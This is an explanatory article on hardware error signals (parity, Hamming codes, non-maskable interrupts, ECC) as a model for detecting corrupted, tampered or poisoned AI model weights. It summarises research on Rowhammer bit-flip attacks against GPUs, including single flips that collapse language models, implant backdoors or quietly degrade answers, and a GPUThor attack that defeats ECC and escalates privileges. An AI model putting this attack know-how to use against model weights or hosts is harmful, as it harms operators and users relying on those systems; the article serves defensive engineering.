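# Hardware error signals as a model for detecting corrupted or tampered AI weights and outputs

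## How computers report corrupted memory, and the argument for doing the same with AI models

A hardware error signal is an alert that a computer's circuits raise when data fails a built-in check. The most familiar kind reports corrupted memory. Memory chips store data as ones and zeros, and background radiation, electrical interference or a failing cell occasionally changes one to the other, an error called a bit flip. Computers with protected memory store a few extra bits computed from the data, recompute them whenever they read it, and interrupt the running program if the stored and recomputed bits differ. The user may lose some work, but the computer does not treat the corrupted data as correct.

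A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, consists mostly of weights, which are stored numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Inference means running the trained network to produce an output. The processor combines the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, with the first layer of weights by multiplying and adding, then passes the results through each later layer until the last one produces an answer. The intermediate results are called activations. A language model works similarly, except that each pass produces a word or part of a word, and the model then runs again to get the next one.

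A neural network with a corrupted weight multiplies by the wrong value but usually still produces an answer in the normal format at the normal speed. A corrupted instruction or address in an ordinary program is easier to notice because it often causes a crash.

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) records a clear case of an image classifier failing while the system's checks showed nothing wrong. The classifier ran on a small circuit board in a proton beam. Its weights, inputs, intermediate data and outputs all passed through the board's 2 gigabytes of external memory, which had no error-correcting code. The classifier repeatedly sorted ten photographs into categories, in random order and in blocks of 100 inferences. In one block, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although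 none of the photographs showed a bird. The process stayed alive, the operating system's log was clean, and the power readings looked normal. A memory test had also found nothing, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory and ran before the inferences started. The wrong answers continued for less than a second before the experimenters reloaded the model on schedule, so it is unknown how long they would have lasted otherwise.

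The experiment does not show whether the memory caused the error. All nine abnormal events, two with corrupted outputs and seven in which the work stopped, began under the wider of two beam settings. The wider beam covered the memory chip, but the team also used it later, on a board that had already absorbed more radiation. Protected memory therefore might or might not have caught this error. The case does show that a model can give the same wrong answer 39 times in a row while every routine sign of health looks normal.

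Silent data corruption occurs when a hardware fault produces a wrong result and the hardware gives no sign of it. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of simulated faults in a data-center graphics processor (GPU, the usual chip for AI), takes this term and three others from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-center hardware designs. A fault is benign if it doesn't change the program's output, and corrected if the machine detects and repairs it. If the machine detects the fault but cannot repair the output, the result is a detected uncorrectable error. Silent data corruption is common enough in large-scale training to plan for. The team behind Google's Gemini models estimated that it could affect their training every one to two weeks, and *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of such errors in language-model training, repeats that figure.

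### Parity, and codes that can repair

The simplest memory check adds one bit, called a parity bit, to a group of bits so that the total number of ones is even. The byte 10110010 has four ones, so its parity bit is 0. If one of the nine bits flips, the count becomes odd and the next read detects the error, but a second flip makes the count even again and hides it. Parity therefore catches any odd number of flips and misses any even number, and it doesn't show which bits flipped.

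The group of bits covered by one parity bit has to stay short, because a longer group is more likely to contain two errors, which parity cannot detect. In *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, Richard Hamming (1950) calculated that if each bit has a small probability *p* of being wrong and one parity bit covers a group of 1/*p* bits, the chance that the whole group is correct is about 1/*e*, or 37%, and the chance of exactly two errors is about 1/(2*e*), or 18%.

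Hamming set out to find codes that could correct errors as well as detect them because he had seen detected errors halt computations. Bell Telephone Laboratories had built two relay computers for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds, with 8,900 relays between them, and in the early period two or three relays failed every day. The machines checked themselves, so these failures did not cause undetected errors in the results. But the computers ran unattended at night and over weekends, and when a detected error halted a computation, as frequently happened, nobody was there to restart it.

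Richard Hamming's central idea was the distance between two patterns of bits, which is the number of positions in which they differ. A code allows only some patterns, its codewords, and its minimum distance is the smallest distance between any two of them. With a minimum distance of 1, a single flip can turn one codeword into another, and the machine can't detect the error. At 2, which parity provides, a single flip always produces a pattern that is not a codeword, so the machine can detect it. At 3, a pattern with one flipped bit is still closer to the original than to any other codeword, so the machine can restore it. At 4, the machine can correct any single flip and also detect any two. Engineers call such a code SECDED, for single error correction, double error detection.

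A small example shows the whole mechanism. Take the four data bits 1011. Hamming's code places them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and keeps positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its own group even:

- Position 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The data bits there are 1, 0 and 1, already even, so position 1 holds 0.
- Position 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7. The data bits are 1, 1 and 1, so position 2 holds 1.
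- Position 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. The data bits are 0, 1 and 1, so position 4 holds 0.

The word is now 0110011. It contains four ones, so an eighth bit, which checks the parity of everything before it, is 0.

On each read, the memory controller (the circuit between processor and memory) recomputes the three group checks. It writes a 1 for each check that fails and a 0 for each that passes, from right to left, and reads the result as a binary number. Hamming chose the groups so that this checking number gives the position of any single flipped bit. Zero means all three checks passed.

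| Positions that flip | Pattern on reading | Checking number | Ones in all eight bits | Controller's response | Data passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0110011 0 | 0 | even | none | 1011 |
| 6 | 0110001 0 | 6 | odd | flips position 6 back | 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 0100001 0 | 5 | even | reports an uncorrectable error | none |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 1011011 0 | 7 | odd | flips position 7 | 1010 |

When position 6 flips, the check on positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 passes and the other two fail. That gives 110, which is 6 in binary, and the repair is correct.

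When positions 3 and 6 both flip, the checking number is 5, even though position 5 is correct. Without the eighth bit, the controller would "repair" position 5 and turn two errors into three. With the eighth bit, the controller can detect that at least two bits are wrong, because a single flip would make the total number of 1s odd, and here the total is even while the checking number is not zero. The controller can't identify which bits flipped, so it reports the error instead of attempting a repair.

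The bottom row is the dangerous one because the repair corrupts data that was intact. The three flips touched only check bits. All three group checks fail, which gives 111, or 7, and the total is odd. A single flip at position 7 of another codeword, 1011010 0, would leave the same pattern, so the controller flips position 7 and returns 1010, changing the value from 11 to 10. If the machine keeps an error log, the log now shows one successfully corrected error.

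A fourth flip, at position 7, would have turned the stored word into that other codeword, and no check would have failed. The guarantee covers only up to two flips. If a word is scrambled at random, this small code reports an uncorrectable error less than half the time. Of the 256 possible eight-bit patterns, 16 are codewords, 128 are one flip away from a codeword, and only 112 lead to an uncorrectable-error report. Using the same code for detection alone would catch every three-bit error, but the machine would also stop for single flips it could have repaired. Hamming noted that a code can give up some correction for more detection.

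Server memory commonly uses an error-correcting code with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. That is the same overhead as one parity bit per byte, which helps explain why correction replaced plain parity wherever people paid for protection. Both schemes are designed for bit flips that are few and mostly independent, but memory on AI chips sometimes produces errors in many bits at once.

### Interrupts that software cannot switch off

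In most computers, a failed check triggers an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor stop what it is doing and run a separate routine called the handler. Keyboards also use interrupts to deliver keystrokes. On the Intel 8086, a close relative of the 8088 used in the first IBM PCs, the processor finishes its current instruction, saves its place in the program to memory, looks up the handler's address in a table, and jumps to that address.

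Programs sometimes need to mask, or temporarily block, interrupts, for instance while they change data that an interrupt handler also uses. They do this by clearing a flag in the processor, which then ignores ordinary interrupt requests. According to Intel's *The 8086 Family Users Manual* (1979), the processor does not store a request on the ordinary line, so the device must keep asserting it until the processor responds. This delay is acceptable for a keystroke. After a memory error, though, the next instruction may use the bad value, and that instruction may belong to the program that masked interrupts.

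The 8086 therefore had a second line, for the non-maskable interrupt (NMI). Software could not disable the NMI inside the processor, which stored a request until it could act on it and gave the NMI priority over the ordinary line. Intel meant it for "catastrophic" events and gave as examples an imminent power failure, a memory error, and a parity error on the bus (the shared wiring that carries data between components).

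IBM's *Technical Reference* (1986) documents that parity covered all of the read/write memory in the PC XT. The chips sat in banks of nine, eight for data and one for parity, and a mismatch triggered the non-maskable interrupt (NMI). Memory on expansion cards reported its errors over a separate wire that led to the same interrupt. The programmer's reference entry *INT 02h (2) Non-Maskable Interrupt (NMI)* describes the default handler, which displayed a parity error message, tried to find the faulty address, and then looped until someone switched the power off. Any unsaved work was lost, and some programmers disliked this enough to write replacement handlers that let them rescue what was left in memory.

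Despite its name, the non-maskable interrupt (NMI) could be blocked on IBM's board. A circuit outside the processor blocked it at power-on until software wrote a value to a particular address, and software could block it again later in the same way. The NMI also depended on the memory whose errors it reported. The handler's four-byte address was stored in a table in the first kilobyte of ordinary memory, so a bit flip there could have sent the processor to the wrong location.

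Later PCs mostly dropped parity memory, according to Linux developer Andi Kleen's *Machine check handling on Linux* (2004). Intel's Pentium brought error reporting back, this time inside the processor, in a feature called machine check. Intel's *Machine-Check Architecture* lists only two kinds of error for the Pentium: parity errors in data the processor was reading, and bus operations that failed to complete. The Pentium Pro turned this into a general scheme, with a standard interrupt (number 18) and a set of registers that record which unit failed, whether the hardware repaired the error, and whether the processor's own state was damaged. By 2011 the scheme also covered caches, memory controllers and the links between processors, according to *Platform-Level Error Handling Strategies for Intel Systems* (Lim and Heaton, 2011). It could also signal on a dedicated pin, so that a separate management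 chip on the board could respond.

Machine checks distinguish errors the hardware has corrected from those it could not correct, which the early PC treated alike. If the hardware has corrected the error, it records it in its registers and the program continues. If it could not, the processor interrupts the program, and Intel warns that the processor cannot ordinarily be relied on to resume afterwards. Kleen's rewritten Linux handler tried to end only the affected program where that was safe, and otherwise stopped the whole system. However, a machine check may arrive hundreds of processor cycles after the instruction that caused it, and the handler can then attribute the error to the wrong program.

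Other processor designs take a similar approach. The OpenPOWER Foundation, which publishes specifications for computers built on IBM's POWER processors, requires a machine check when a read from memory hits a parity error or an error that the error-correcting code cannot fix. It warns against using ordinary interrupts for errors that need immediate action, because the response may come too slowly and software may have masked those interrupts. The machine may halt if further processing would put data at risk. Hardware can report an error only where it has a detector, and the specification leaves undefined whether software ever recognizes a failure that no detector covers.

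Kleen's reason for this machinery applies well beyond memory. Even on a desktop, he wrote, it is better to tell the user that the hardware failed than to give wrong results silently or crash at random. In a cluster, the failing task should stop so that other software can rerun it elsewhere.

### The argument in four premises

Much of what happens during AI inference has no detector of this kind. The case for adding one rests on an analogy with protected memory, and the analogy is easier to judge as an explicit argument:

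1. There is a reference. Valid data satisfies a known relation that most corrupted data breaks.
2. The check covers what the computer actually uses, at the time it uses it.
3. The checker and its signal are independent of the thing they check, and software cannot ignore them.
4. Stopping or retrying costs less than using wrong data.

Therefore AI inference should have such signals.

These premises are close to true for protected memory, with the exceptions already described. In an AI model, the weights, arithmetic, activations and final answers are different things to check, and each premise could be true of one and false of another.

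Memory satisfies the premise that there is a reference to check against, because the computer adds check bits when it writes data, regardless of what the data means. Weights also look promising because they normally stay the same throughout inference, so an operator can compute a fingerprint of the approved version and compare it with the running copy. Activations change with every input, and monitors that watch behavior have to compare it with what is typical. *TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware monitor for AI on small devices that is meant to detect corrupted weights, deceptive inputs, and inputs unlike the training data. The monitor can flag a single inference, but for persistent problems it also accumulates flags over many inferences before deciding, whereas a parity checker needs only one read. The main difficulty for this premise is that activations and answers have no check bits,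 and a fingerprint cannot reveal something harmful that the weights learned in training, because the approved version contains it too.

How much corruption a check can catch depends partly on when it runs. A memory controller checks each word as it reads it, which gives much stronger coverage than the test in the proton-beam experiment, where the software checked a small part of memory and then ran the model. Testing the model from time to time falls somewhere in between. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a study that disturbed a plug-in AI accelerator with electromagnetic pulses, considers running a reference image through the model at intervals and comparing the answer with the expected one. This test detects only corruption that changes the result for that image, and a fault can go undetected until the next test. An objection to relying on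 memory checks is that they can't detect errors that occur after the processor has read a number, so a faulty multiplier can still produce a wrong answer from correct weights.

I think independence matters more for AI than it did for the PC, but only because it is tempting to ask the model itself.

A corrupted network uses its corrupted weights to produce any report on its own health, so that report is weak evidence. An external check can take very little effort to add. On the Neural Compute Stick, a timer on the host computer caught every hang in the experiments, and adding it was the only change to the inference program. The timer could not catch wrong answers that arrived on time. Someone with enough control over a machine can also disable a signal that software is not supposed to be able to ignore, such as a non-maskable interrupt (NMI). The manual for one later PC board, *PCI/ISA System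 Board*, lists the start-up message "PRESS F1 TO DISABLE NMI". An attacker with similar access could disable an AI monitor too.

The concern about undetected errors goes back to a contrast that Hamming drew in 1950. In a telephone exchange, many paths work in parallel, so a passing fault produces only a few wrong numbers. A digital computer runs one long chain of operations through the same equipment, so an undetected error invalidates everything after it. A flipped weight can do similar lasting harm, since every later inference may use it until someone reloads the model. Retrying often takes little work. Reloading restored normal accuracy in every case of persistent corruption on the *Neural Compute Stick 2*. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that recomputing the latest training step after an alarm effectively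 limited the damage in language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

Stopping the model at every alarm also does more harm when more of the alarms are false. Suppose a real fault affects one inference in a million, and a detector catches every fault but also raises a false alarm on one healthy inference in a thousand. It would then stop the model about a thousand times for every real fault. Parity checks raise almost no false alarms, because a mismatch always means that some bit has changed. Even a true alarm may not justify stopping, because a neural network can behave more like Hamming's telephone exchange than his computer. Altenbernd and colleagues note that silent corruption is sometimes only harmless numerical noise.

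## Accidental corruption, tampering and poisoning: what can go wrong with a model's weights

Three things can go wrong with a model's weights. They differ in how the running version relates to the reference copy, which is the approved version or a fingerprint of it:

- Corruption: the running weights differ from the reference copy by accident, for example because radiation flipped a bit in memory.
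- Tampering: the running weights differ from the reference copy because someone without the authority to change them did so on purpose after approval.
- Poisoning: the running weights match the reference copy, but someone put harmful behavior into the model through its training, before approval, so the reference copy contains it too.

Comparing the weights with the reference copy therefore misses poisoning. It also can't tell corruption from tampering, because a bit looks the same whether an attacker or a cosmic ray flipped it. The difference still matters when choosing a check. In the small Hamming code described earlier, four particular flips turned one codeword into another and passed every test. An accident will rarely flip exactly those four bits, but an attacker who knows the code can pick them. A check against tampering therefore has to involve something the attacker can't compute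 or replace, such as a secret key.

Security researchers distinguish tampering from poisoning in roughly the same way. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, study backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains an attacker's chosen trigger. For instance, a traffic-sign classifier might read speed limits correctly until the trigger appears, and then read every sign as a stop sign. They separate backdoors that an attacker inserts during training from those that an attacker inserts by flipping bits in the running model. Both methods can produce the same hidden behavior, but the first is poisoning and the second is tampering.

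The three definitions don't cover accidental damage that is already in the reference copy. A silent hardware error during training could cause it, and so could a bit flip while the publisher exports the file, before anyone computes the fingerprint. The damaged version would then pass every later fingerprint check. Detecting this damage is the same problem as detecting poisoning.

### Four hard cases

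If a bit flips and no output changes, the weights are still corrupted, because they no longer match the reference copy. Researchers who classify faults by outcome would instead call the flip benign or masked. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) uses "masked". Classifying by outcome works in an experiment, where the researchers know which bit they flipped. An operator who sees only right answers can't tell whether a flip is harmless or whether the input that exposes it hasn't come up yet.

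Authorized compression is harder to classify because it deliberately changes almost every stored number. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple form of it. The method divides the largest weight in a group by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every weight to a whole number of steps, which fits in 8 bits. If the largest weight is 0.5, the step is about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.015625 becomes 4 steps, or 0.015748. This isn't tampering if the model's owner ordered it. It makes sense to approve the compressed model as a new release with its own reference copy, because comparing it with the original would show mismatches almost everywhere and hide any real fault.

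Models that keep training while in use need a new reference copy after every update. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues continued to train six small image and speech classifiers and found that up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights changed. An operator who fingerprints such a model only after each update will also accept as correct any bits that flipped since the previous fingerprint.

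Suppose a company takes a well-known open model, trains it further so that it gives dangerous medical advice, and signs the result with its own key. The valid signature shows that the company released this file and that nobody has changed it since. Relative to the company's reference copy, this is poisoning, and no integrity check will find it. But if someone passed the same file off as the original open model, that would be tampering, and the file's fingerprint wouldn't match the original's.

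A similar question about whose reference copy counts arises when a provider promises customers a large model but quietly runs a cheaper one. The provider chose the cheaper model, so all of its own checks pass. Compared with the model the customer agreed to buy, though, the weights have been replaced on purpose, which is tampering. The customer can't make that comparison because the weights are on the provider's machines. Detecting the swap would take evidence that the provider can't forge, such as attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is running. Whether serving a compressed version of the promised model counts as tampering depends on what the provider promised.

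### Why one bit can matter far more than another

Many language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent *E*, and seven bits give a fraction *F*. For ordinary values, the weight is

± 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/128).

The weight 0.015625 is 2^−6, so *E* is 121, or 01111001 in binary, and *F* is 0. The effect of a flip depends on where it lands:

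| Bit that flips | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| lowest fraction bit | 0.015747 | 0.8% larger |
| top fraction bit | 0.023438 | 50% larger |
| lowest exponent bit | 0.007813 | half as large |
| sign bit | −0.015625 | same size, opposite sign |
| top exponent bit | 5.3 × 10^36 | 2^128 times as large |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes this weight by almost exactly as much as the authorized compression did, so the size of a change doesn't show whether anyone approved it.

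Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to *E*, which raises it from 121 to 249. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that position, and nearly all weights are that small, so a flip there almost always makes the weight larger in magnitude. Each output of a layer is a sum of many products, and a single product of around 10^36 outweighs all the others. For some weights, the flip produces infinity or a code meaning "not a number".

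Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how much the bit's position matters. They used a different 16-bit format, FP16, and flipped single bits in the activations of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini while it read yes-or-no questions. The model's accuracy was 84% without faults, 63% with flips in the top exponent bit, and above 80% with flips in any other position. When the position was chosen at random, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on average. The top exponent bit could account for about all of that loss, because a 21-point drop in one of sixteen positions averages out to 1.3 points.

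The number format limits how much damage a flip can do. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one usually multiplies a weight by 65,536 rather than 2^128. Eight-bit whole numbers are safer still. In the compression example, the worst flip turns the stored 4 into −124, which changes the weight to about −0.49. That is no larger in magnitude than the largest weight in its group. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from flips in 8-bit whole numbers, followed by FP16, a 32-bit format, and then BF16.

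### One flip on a real graphics card

The experiments described so far changed bits in software. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) flipped them in the memory hardware of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card using Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory. It was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, and it produced eight flips across the four memory banks it targeted. The attacker and the victim shared the card, and its optional error-correcting code was switched off.

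The team tested four of these flips on five image classifiers with FP16 weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. Before the flips, the classifiers sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 57% to 80% accuracy. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit of a weight. Either one alone cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to below 0.1%, and no model scored above 0.12%, when random guessing would score about 0.1%.

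The other two flips landed on fraction bits, and no model lost more than 0.08 percentage points.

These results are the worst of 50 attempts for each flip and model, with the flip landing on a different weight each time. But the team moved the target at random instead of searching for a sensitive weight, and eight attempts were enough to cut the models' accuracy by more than 99% on average. The attack produced no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080, and none of its flips landed on the top exponent bit in models with 32-bit weights.

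### Random flips and chosen flips

Accidental bit flips can occur anywhere, and most have little effect. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues injected one random flip at a time into three language models with about 4 to 9 billion weights. The models' average accuracy fell by no more than about 5 points on any of the 13 tasks. Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million random faults into several language models, flipping two bits in the same weight to imitate memory errors that error-correcting code can't repair. Performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% at most. The generated text often got noticeably worse even where the accuracy score looked fine, so they don't conclude that the models are resilient.

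Average results also hide rare catastrophic failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials in which about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits were flipped at random in OPT-125M, a small language model. The model stayed close to normal in most trials but failed catastrophically in 26. When the researchers replayed the flips from some of the failed trials one at a time, they found some that could cause the collapse on their own.

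An attacker who can choose which bit to flip can often ruin a model's accuracy with one flip. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched for the most damaging single flips in seven language models, including Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. With BF16 weights, one flip cut every model's score on a multiple-choice test to 0%, from between 53% and 77%. Guessing would score 25%, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. With 8-bit weights, one flip was usually enough, although one case took seven. These are the best results of three searches, each scored on only 100 questions, but the drops are too large for that to matter much.

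Guo and colleagues considered only flips that kept the changed weight within the normal range for its layer. A simple test for abnormally large weights would catch the 5.3 × 10^36 in the BF16 example but miss all of these flips. In Qwen3-14B they found 40 flips that could each push the multiple-choice score below the level of guessing. The model has about 237 billion weight bits, so a random flip would hit one of those 40 about once in six billion tries. There are certainly other damaging bits, since the search kept only its 100 best candidates and excluded the huge jumps, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much an attacker gains by choosing which bit to flip.

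It is hard to choose which bits to flip, though. Wang and colleagues tested the top 64 bits chosen by each of five existing methods for finding damaging bits, flipping them one at a time in Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Of the 960 flips, 747 reduced the model's accuracy by less than a tenth. This may be partly because most of the methods select bits to flip together. The models also differed a lot, with 120 of the 320 flips on Mistral at least halving accuracy, compared with only 3 on Gemma.

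An attacker can do serious damage without knowing the weights. Compression usually leaves a few small groups of numbers in a more precise format, and Abumandour and colleagues found that bit flips there do the most damage. In four compressed language models, 64 flips spread at random over all the weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing in at most 12.5% of runs. When the flips landed only in the sensitive groups, at least 81.5% of runs reached that level within 64 flips, and the median successful run needed no more than 24. The team also carried out the attack on a real computer using Rowhammer, and the median run reduced all four models to guessing. Defenders therefore have reason to check those small groups most often.

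### Changes that leave ordinary accuracy intact

A model that collapses is fairly easy to notice, because its answers turn into nonsense or an infinite value stops the program with an error. The bit flips in *SilentStriker* (2025) are harder to spot. About 20 chosen flips in an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, or 40 in a 4-bit version, sharply reduced its accuracy on math problems. Its writing stayed almost as natural as before, so a user who can't check the math would have little reason to suspect a fault.

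Some flips also leave accuracy close to normal, so someone watching only the score would miss them. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one method chose 64 flips for Llama-2-7B. At least 14 of them made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions but reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, studied how quiet flips affect individual answers. They flipped single bits in stored activations, not in weights. Language-model servers often process a shared opening instruction once, keep the resulting activations in memory, and reuse them for every request that begins with the same text. The experiments used Qwen3-8B and questions it had previously answered correctly. The figures below are for flips in the top fraction bit.

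| Task | Correct answers that changed | Share of those changes that made the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 13% | 2.3% |
| difficult multiple choice | 64% | 6.0% |
| trivia | 0.5% | 59% |

In the trivia test, accuracy fell only on the 11% of questions that the model already sometimes got wrong, so the new mistakes looked like its ordinary ones. Watching for changed answers wouldn't have helped much either. When the researchers changed only which requests the server processed together, with no flip, 11% of the programming answers changed, nearly as many as with a flip. They conclude that operators should check the stored data rather than rely on monitoring the outputs.

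Backdoors are the strongest reason for that approach. Li and colleagues found that flipping a single bit is enough to implant one in a model with full-precision weights, and *FlipVLA* (2026) reports a similar attack that uses a limited number of flips on models that control robots. These attacks are less precise on real hardware than in theory, because Rowhammer can also flip bits the attacker didn't plan for. *ROBBIN* (2026) notes that these extra flips can weaken the backdoor or noticeably reduce the model's ordinary accuracy.

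When a backdoor works as planned, though, testing the model on ordinary inputs might never reveal it, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Comparing all the weights with the reference copy doesn't require finding the trigger, and it can detect one changed bit as reliably as a million.

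## Error-correcting memory on AI chips and the errors it misses

Memory is the only part of AI hardware that already signals errors the way protected PCs and servers do. Many graphics cards can protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC). The code works on any data, so it protects weights and activations without changes to the AI software.

ECC detects only changes to stored bits between a write and a read. If a program overwrites a weight in the normal way, the card computes new check bits for the new value, and later reads produce no error. An attacker who can write to a model's memory could therefore replace every weight without causing an ECC error.

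### What ECC costs and which cards use it

ECC is optional on the NVIDIA RTX A6000, the workstation card on which *GPUHammer* ruined five image classifiers. With ECC on, the card stores 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, an overhead of 6.25%, or 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. ECC can also slow AI inference on this card by up to 10%, according to the *GPUHammer* team, quoted in The Hacker News (2025).

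NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code it uses. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from the A6000's behavior that each 32 bytes carries two separate SECDED codes, with 8 check bits for each 16 bytes of data. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, so the card can repair one flipped bit across those eight weights.

Eight check bits for every 16 bytes of data is half the overhead of typical server memory, and it looks slightly too small for the full SECDED guarantee. Eight check bits can give 256 different results. A SECDED code needs a separate result for a flip at each position, and it can use at most half of the 256 for this because it needs the rest to detect pairs of flips. That covers 128 positions, but 16 bytes of data and 8 check bits make 136. Either NVIDIA's code differs a little from this description, or some pairs of flips give the same result as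 a single flip and the card corrects them wrongly.

The A6000's response depends on the error, much as with a machine check. If it corrects the error, the program continues and a counter of corrected errors goes up by one. If it detects an error it can't correct, it ends every program running on it and can't be used until someone resets it. At the reset, it replaces the affected row of memory with a spare.

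According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, cards from NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations that support on-die ECC turn it on automatically, while owners of earlier models have to check the setting themselves. On-die ECC uses a code inside the memory chip to repair data before the chip sends it out. The Hacker News reported that the H100 and RTX 5090 are unaffected by *GPUHammer* because they have on-die ECC. Lin and colleagues point out, however, that on-die ECC makes errors less visible and can still fail when several bits flip, and that other attacks have already flipped bits in ordinary computer memory that has it.

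People who rent a card may not get to choose whether ECC is on. Lin and colleagues rented three of the cards in their experiments from a cloud provider that left ECC off and didn't let customers turn it on.

### Why the number of flips matters so much

Even natural errors don't quite fit SECDED's assumption that bit flips are few and independent. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues (2021) exposed a data-center card's HBM2 memory (stacked chips close to the processor) to a neutron beam. When one error flipped several bits, the flips tended to cluster, which the team attributes to the memory's physical layout. They also describe multi-bit errors as a growing share of the total.

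An attacker can break both assumptions on purpose. *GPUThor* is a Rowhammer attack that needs only permission to run an ordinary program on the card. It strikes its target rows about 6.6 times as intensively as *GPUHammer* did. The team attacked four banks of memory, for 24 hours each, on each of four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. All four use a type of memory called GDDR6. With ECC off, they counted these flips:

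| Card | Flips per gigabyte | 16-byte blocks with two flips | Number expected by chance | 16-byte blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 266 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 49 | 0 |

The chance column is a rough calculation. If *n* flips land at random among *M* blocks, about *n*²/(2*M*) blocks get two of them. On the A5000, 94,389 flips fell among about 16.8 million blocks, which gives 266. Across all four cards, the actual total was 387, compared with about 335 expected by chance, so the number of flips explains most of the pairs without any targeting by the attack.

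Because that formula squares the number of flips, doubling the flips quadruples the expected number of pairs in the same block. *GPUHammer* produced 16 flips per gigabyte, and at that rate chance would put two flips in the same block about twice in a million gigabytes. ECC therefore looked like a complete answer, and in July 2025 NVIDIA told owners that it mitigated the problem, as The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) recounts. *GPUThor* later produced thousands of times as many flips.

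A SECDED code should report the 387 double flips. The two triple flips are worse, because the code can miscorrect them without reporting an error. The paper's count comes from cards with ECC off, so it shows the errors the code would have had to handle, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says they all happened with ECC on.

### What happened with ECC switched on

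Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. Attacking four banks produced 94 detected uncorrectable errors, about one per hour of hammering, and one case of silent data corruption. The Hacker News reports a lower rate, one detected error every two hours, from a day's attack on a single bank. The team estimates one every 20 minutes for the A5000.

In the silent case, three bits flipped in one block. The card then flipped a fourth bit, counted this as a corrected error and let the program continue. The small Hamming code described earlier failed in the same way after three flips, but this failure happened on a commercial AI chip.

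A ratio of 94 alarms to one silent error would be good protection against accidents, but it overstates the protection against an attacker who prepares. The ratio describes someone who hammers memory without knowing which cells are weak. An attacker can find the weak cells and flip the same ones again later. Lin and colleagues found that about four days of searching was enough to locate damaging combinations of two or three flips without setting off an uncorrectable error along the way.

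### Ten milliseconds between detection and stopping

An attacker could also use the detected errors. In textbook SECDED, the controller reports a double flip and withholds the data. The A6000 passed the data on and also attempted a repair, which added more errors. Between 2 and 13 bits were wrong afterward, with an average of about 5.

Programs on the card then kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver ended them, and they could use the corrupted data during that time. At a billion cycles per second, 10 milliseconds is 10 million cycles. The late machine checks that troubled Linux developers arrived hundreds of processor cycles after the fault.

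This delay may not matter much for ordinary inference. Once the error occurs, the computer's main processor can't issue new commands to the card, so a server probably couldn't collect a wrong answer computed during the delay. The delay may matter more if a hostile program is already running on the card, since that program doesn't need new commands.

Lin and colleagues used the delay to take over the whole computer. They corrupted a page table, the card's record of where each program's data is stored and what memory the program may reach. This let their program read and write memory belonging to others, including the main processor. The program gained administrator rights in less than a millisecond, and those rights remained after the card shut it down. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 could be used for this attack.

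The attack through detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off, a setting the paper describes as common on Ubuntu Linux. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. The silent error caused no crash, so the attacker had no deadline, and the takeover succeeded even with the IOMMU on.

None of this involved changing a model's weights, but an attacker with that much access could easily do so. The new weights would arrive through ordinary writes, so they would have valid check bits. An administrator can also turn ECC off. In the detected cases, the error signal ended the offending program, but only after the program had obtained the data. To prevent this, the check has to pass before the data is released.

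### Alarms that an attacker can cause

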